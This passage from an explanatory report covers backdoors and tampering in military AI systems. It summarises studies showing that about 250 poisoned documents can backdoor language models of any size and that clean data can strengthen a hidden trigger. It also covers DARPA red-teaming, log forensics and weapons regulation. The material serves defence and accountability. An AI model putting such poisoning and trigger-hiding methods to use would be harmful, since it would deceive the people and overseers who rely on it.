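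| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Choosing actions in a simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Analysing network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These scores are good, but a buyer needs to know whether a particular model has a backdoor. Suppose 1 per cent of the models on offer have one, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of clean models. A flagged model then has an 8 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, and an unflagged one about 0.1 per cent. Most flagged models would therefore be clean, but the detector would still help the buyer decide which models to examine more closely.

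The perfect score for language models is also only partly reassuring, because every planted trigger in that round worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers tried the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. But in an earlier language round, weaker backdoors reduced the typical score by less than 0.05.

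Detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of model to another, so the perfect result on language models is poor evidence about a drone's image recogniser. Removing a known backdoor without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem. The programme did not cover language models with more than seven billion weights, which excludes today's leading ones, but this gap matters less for a drone's recogniser, which is usually much smaller.

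Clean models can behave as if they had a backdoor. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans". These weaknesses caused false alarms, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it without tampering with the model's training.

### How much poisoned data is enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes poisoned examples in language models, as developers once had reason to think. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

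The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which for these models would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

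Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more data. In related tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. They also did not test image recognition, so the figure of 250 may not apply to pictures of vehicles. Still, an armed force cannot assume that a model is safe just because only a small percentage of its training data is doubtful.

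Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In their main experiment, a language model trained on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of the questions that contained the trigger, a person's name, but not to questions with other names. None of the lists contained a German word, so a person checking them would have found nothing suspicious.

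A simple equation suggests why. Suppose a model attributes an unusual behaviour partly to the task, with strength a, and partly to the trigger, with strength b. In the poisoned examples, task and trigger always occur together, so the data establish only that

a + b = 1.

Clarke and colleagues argue that without clean examples, training tends to attribute the behaviour to the task, so the behaviour does not appear when the user asks about something else. With clean examples, which have the same task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, training attributes the behaviour to the trigger instead, and the trigger alone then produces it.

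Most of these experiments used small language models, but one used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a white patch in a corner as the trigger. Adding correctly labelled pictures without the patch made the patch more likely to cause a particular mistake, raising the rate from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. This suggests the effect is not limited to language, though recognising digits is much easier than recognising vehicles from the air.

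An armed force that checks a supplier's data by training a trial model on that data alone could therefore find no backdoor, then create one by adding its own clean pictures. It should test both each delivery and the final model trained on the combined data.

### SABER and weapons in service

The experiments above took place on computers under controlled conditions. DARPA's SABER programme aims to test AI systems on vehicles in realistic military settings. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes two nine-month series of exercises, the first with an autonomous ground vehicle and the second with drones. A red team may combine physical objects, electronic warfare and computer intrusions, as long as the aim is to affect the AI.

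The main measure for the ground vehicle is how much the red team reduces its average speed, and for the drone it is how often the mission fails. Average speed is a sensible measure of continual interference, but a poor measure of a backdoor that causes a single mistake at a critical moment.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that SABER's exercises will include poisoned data pipelines but not language models. The programme assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences. It operates at the Secret level, and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May, so work is probably still under way. DARPA had not publicly reported any findings by early December 2026.

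No backdoor in a fielded weapon's AI model appears to be publicly known. More broadly, according to the web page for DARPA's SABER programme, nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings, and the risks remain largely unknown. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because the Pentagon has had little ability to test deployed systems for backdoors.

### What a log could show after a mistake

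Suppose a drone's recogniser labels a school bus as a military lorry. To investigate, the owner needs the exact picture the model received, the label and confidence score it produced, the time, and hashes of the weights file and of the software that prepares pictures for the model. A software version number is not enough if technicians can replace the weights separately. For a model that chooses actions based partly on earlier inputs, the log should also include those inputs.

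1. They compare the hash of the weights with that of the approved model. If it differs, somebody replaced or altered the file after approval. If it matches, any backdoor was already there.
2. They run the stored picture through the same model again. If the mistake does not recur, a hardware fault or an incomplete record is more likely than a backdoor.
3. They run it through earlier versions. If version 6 gives the right answer and version 7 the wrong one, they can concentrate on the data and training that changed between the two.
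4. They cover parts of the picture one at a time. If the answer becomes correct when they cover a small sticker, the sticker contributed to the mistake.

The stored picture is especially valuable because it may be an input that no test could have found. Goldwasser and colleagues report that, in the random Fourier construction, anyone who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor with any other input. A log could therefore expose the key, so the owner would have to keep it secret. In the signature construction, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones, but the backdoored model and a clean copy would still disagree on a stored one.

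The saved pictures have to be exact, because ordinary video compression changes pixel values and could erase a faint trigger. At ten uncompressed colour pictures of 640 by 480 pixels a second, an hour would take 33 gigabytes. The drone could instead hold the last minute of pictures, about 550 megabytes, and save it permanently when a weapon fires or the crew disagrees with the model's output. This is better than keeping only the pictures in which the model reports a target, which would miss a trigger that hides a target from the model. A small random sample from the rest of the flight would help show how the model normally behaves.

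Even with a good log, a triggered mistake may look ordinary. A recogniser that is wrong 2 per cent of the time makes about 200 mistakes in 10,000 pictures, and three more caused by a trigger would not stand out. The trigger may also be a common object that works only sometimes. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which one image recogniser had 16 planted triggers. When a picture contained a fork, the recogniser reported a cicada 30.8 per cent of the time. Investigators who repeated such a scene once would probably see no mistake and might blame the original mistake on the lighting.

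Logs from many flights can reveal that a recogniser tends to fail when a particular marking is present. Suppose the marking appeared in eight separate encounters and the recogniser was wrong in six. If its normal error rate is 2 per cent and its errors are independent, the chance of at least six errors is less than one in 500 million. Pictures from one encounter would be much weaker evidence, because the same glare or viewing angle could have spoiled them all.

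Such a pattern would show that the marking is linked to the mistakes, but not that somebody planted a backdoor. The model may have learned an accidental shortcut, as with the cows on grass. To tell the difference, investigators need the developer's records of where each training picture came from, who labelled it and when it was added to the training set. If the mislabelled pictures came from many sources over several years, carelessness is more likely. If they all came from one contractor in the same week, investigators would have reason to examine that contractor's staff and computers.

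## Rules on tampering and records, and who answers when the record is missing

Investigators can trace a mislabelled training picture to a contractor only if the developer kept records and has to hand them over. The same applies to flight logs and command records. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires protection against intruders but sets no period for keeping logs. The European Union's AI Act sets one but exempts armed forces. Governments at the United Nations agreed only in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons.

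### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

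The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, such as the RQ-170 reconnaissance drone.

The original version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current version (2023) refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which covers more intrusions because someone can mislead a drone without taking control of it. In the 2012 Texas test, for example, the helicopter was still following its order to hover when false signals brought it down. The 2023 version also counts cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing as possible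 causes of a weapon's failure.

Designers must include "appropriate" cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder to extract or alter what is inside a device. The protection must match the possible consequences of an attack on the wrong target or of outside interference. If the weapon uses AI, designers must also make it resilient against spoofing and other deliberate attacks.

Repeated cyber tests must then show that the weapon can survive attacks on its software and networks. The requirement applies however the service buys the weapon and whether or not the Pentagon's independent test office oversees it. On paper, the directive therefore covers the fast-track projects, most of which GAO found were missing from that office's list. After a change to the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The service must also monitor whether other changes,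 such as a new operating environment, require more tests of the weapon's resistance to interference.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials check that the cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures are in place. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. An armed drone whose crew selects every target therefore needs no such approval, though the design and testing rules still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

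### What it leaves to programme offices

The directive requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit. It also requires the test office to set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. But it does not list the events that a weapon must log, state how long anyone must keep the log, require a tamper-evident format or give outside investigators a right to see it. Other Pentagon rules or a weapon's contract may fill some of these gaps. Where they do not, the programme office that manages the weapon decides.

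Two programme offices could therefore both comply with the directive even if one kept every command for ten years and sent summaries to another agency, while the other let each drone overwrite its log after 20 flight hours. If someone reported a suspicious strike a month after it happened, only the first office would have records to examine.

The test office that is supposed to set the data standards lost much of its staff in 2025. Outsiders also can do little to check how well the directive works because, according to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the reviews or to which weapons.

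### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Under one of them, states developing or buying such weapons should consider safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing".

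GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, does not mention hacking, cybersecurity, logs or traceability, but some of its provisions would still apply to an intrusion. It says states should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and be able to deactivate them in time, both of which are hard to do if an intruder has control. The draft also calls for measures to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. This provision would not clearly cover the most obvious kind of tampering, entering a new destination, because the intruder's action would itself be human intervention.

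The draft requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Because these mechanisms are internal, the state that owned the weapon would investigate itself, using whatever records it had chosen to keep.

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. Their chair listed its subjects, including human control, reducing risks and accountability, but did not mention hacking or records, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Turkey said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations, according to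 a United Nations transcript. The final wording was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it, and it may differ from the December draft.

On 21 November the convention's members decided to develop new rules within two years. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome and that human rights groups were disappointed. According to CNA's article of the same title (2026), the United States and Israel also opposed a stronger agreement, and the decision left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Negotiators could still add a duty to keep records, but a state that wants to choose its own form of human control is unlikely to welcome foreign inspection of its logs.

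### The EU AI Act and police systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it does apply to police. If an army lent its recognition software to a police force for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would cover that use.

Only some police drones count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, where the law allows this, and assessing how reliable evidence is. Software that picks a wanted person out of a crowd in a drone's video would qualify, but an autopilot is not on the list merely because police use it.

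A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For identification at a distance, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The supplier and the police force must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The supplier must give the authorities access to its logs if they make a reasoned request.

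These duties would solve some problems with police records, such as a shared account that hides who confirmed a match. But six months is short for a serious dispute. The US Air Force took more than eleven months to publish its explanation of the August 2025 Reaper loss, and a lawsuit may start later than that. The Act also does not expressly require tamper-evident logs or a copy held by someone else, so an administrator might be able to edit the only copy.

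The cybersecurity duty requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. After a serious incident, a supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This would stop a supplier from quietly replacing a suspect model before anyone had examined it.

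The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Suppliers and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### A strike that nobody admits to ordering

Suppose an armed drone kills civilians at 14:07. The officer at the controls denies having ordered the strike, and the government says that foreign intruders sent the command. There are at least four possible explanations:

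- The officer gave the order.
- Malicious software in the ground control station gave it under the officer's login.
- An outsider sent a false command by radio.
- The drone released the weapon because of a fault or a decision by its own software.

Fragments and video may establish whose weapon it was, but not which explanation is right. The table shows what the records could add. Its last column covers the case where the drone and the station each keep a tamper-evident log and send summaries every ten seconds to an outside body, such as a court or a neutral government.

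| Party | No log | Ordinary log kept by the government | Tamper-evident log with outside summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Has only a denial and colleagues' testimony | Can point to the absence of an order, but the government could have removed or added one | Can prove that the station's log contained no order and that nobody changed it later |
| Government | Cannot support its claim of a hack | Can show a foreign command, but could have invented it afterwards | Can prove that the entry existed within seconds of the strike, but not who sent the command |
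| Victims' lawyers | Can identify the weapon, but not who gave the order | Can use entries that contradict the government, but cannot trust those that help it | Can prove that the government has changed or withheld entries |

An ordinary log is most convincing when it is evidence against whoever kept it. If the government claims its system was hacked but its own log shows the officer's order, few people will suspect the government of inventing that entry.

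Bayes' rule shows how much the protection matters. Suppose investigators start with a 5 per cent chance of a hack, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a government would claim a hack 90 per cent of the time if there had been one, and 30 per cent of the time if there had not, because the claim is convenient. The government's claim then triples the odds of a hack to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 per cent.

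The investigators then find that the drone recorded a release command, but the station's log has no matching order. They would expect this mismatch in only 60 per cent of hacks, because malicious software in the station might create matching entries. With an ordinary log, they might also expect it in 30 per cent of cases without a hack, because someone could have deleted the officer's order. With the tamper-evident log, a later deletion would show, so they might expect the mismatch in only 2 per cent of such cases.

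With the ordinary log, odds = 3/19 × 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 6/19, or 24 per cent.

With the tamper-evident log, odds = 3/19 × 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 90/19, or 83 per cent.

These percentages are invented, but the same mismatch is much stronger evidence when nobody could have created it later. A government that controlled the logging software could still falsify an entry before the next summary, but it would have about ten seconds to do so, instead of the days it might otherwise have after learning that civilians had died.

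The tamper-evident log could also wrongly incriminate the officer. If malicious software used the officer's session to send the command, both logs would contain a matching, unaltered order. The officer would then need other evidence, such as a video of the control room or proof that the station was running unapproved software.

Summaries of a log could not replace the log itself if the government withheld it. An outside body could instead hold an encrypted copy, with the key split between the government and a court so that neither could open it alone. Armed forces would probably object that this puts target lists at risk, and the government could still refuse to supply its part of the key.

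### Who answers without a record

A missing log can have opposite effects in different courts. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove that the officer gave the order, so a missing record helps the officer. In a dispute between states, the International Court of Justice can draw inferences when one side controls the evidence. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the court held that a state unable to obtain direct proof may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

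A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, but generally not for what a foreign intruder does with a stolen weapon. It therefore has a reason to claim that it was hacked, and a reason not to keep logs if it expects them to contain embarrassing entries. The victims' lawyers could still argue that the state was negligent if it flew a drone with a flaw it had known about for months.

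A treaty could reduce this incentive by presuming that the owner ordered the strike unless the owner produces the required records. This would be unfair if the enemy had destroyed the drone and its log, so the presumption should depend only on records the owner could have kept safe, such as the station's log and the summaries the station received before the link failed.

An enemy might also hack a drone to get its owner blamed. Senator Gallego's office published questions to Defense Secretary Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents in order to undermine American rights to use foreign bases and airspace. A trustworthy log protects the owner of a hacked weapon as well as the victims.

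### Klincewicz's argument against autonomous weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argue that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger. The philosopher Michał Klincewicz replied in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make lawful decisions in battle, a weapon must represent its surroundings in a usable form and work out which facts matter.
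2. Only very complex software could do this.
3. Complex software has security flaws, so intruders will be able to take over such weapons.
4. The consequences of hacked weapons would far outweigh the benefit of machines that feel no fear or anger and always follow orders.

The conclusion is limited to this one moral case for autonomous weapons. An army might still want them because they are faster or cheaper.

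One reply is that intruders can also attack crewed and remotely piloted weapons. Malicious software infected ground equipment for remotely piloted drones at Creech, and military test teams broke into several weapon systems in the tests that GAO reviewed. The argument therefore holds only if autonomy adds more wrongful strikes through hacking than it prevents by reducing misconduct. In an invented example, fear and anger cause four wrongful strikes in 10,000 missions with remotely piloted drones, and hacking causes one. If hacking caused three wrongful strikes in the same number of autonomous missions, autonomous drones would still be better as long as their own mistakes caused fewer than two. Nobody has reliable figures for such a comparison.

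Klincewicz's case is stronger if one flaw affects a whole fleet. Suppose each of 200 crews has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of committing a wrongful attack. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, but many at once are very unlikely. Now suppose 200 autonomous drones share a flaw that has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an intruder take over all of them. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the same, 0.2, but they would all happen together. That could start a war, so 200 simultaneous attacks may do much more than 200 times the harm of one.

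DARPA's work on the Little Bird helicopter weakens the third step, because a small, formally verified kernel can confine an intruder who breaks into complex software. But the kernel cannot confine the software that selects targets in the same way if that software also decides when to fire. A separate officer's approval would restore the protection, but the weapon would no longer be fully autonomous.

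Another strong reply is that an autonomous drone depends less on its radio link. A remotely piloted drone must accept commands throughout its flight, whereas an autonomous one could ignore every radio message after take-off. Doing so would close one route for intruders and make jamming less useful. But the drone would still be vulnerable to false navigation signals, a tampered update or a changed mission file, and its owner could not call it back.

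The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned systems from starting to choose their own targets when they lost the link. The 2023 version omits that rule. A weapon with such a mode would now count as autonomous and normally need the senior officials' approval. If it did not use its radio at all, it also could not send log summaries in flight, so its owner would find it harder to prove tampering afterwards.
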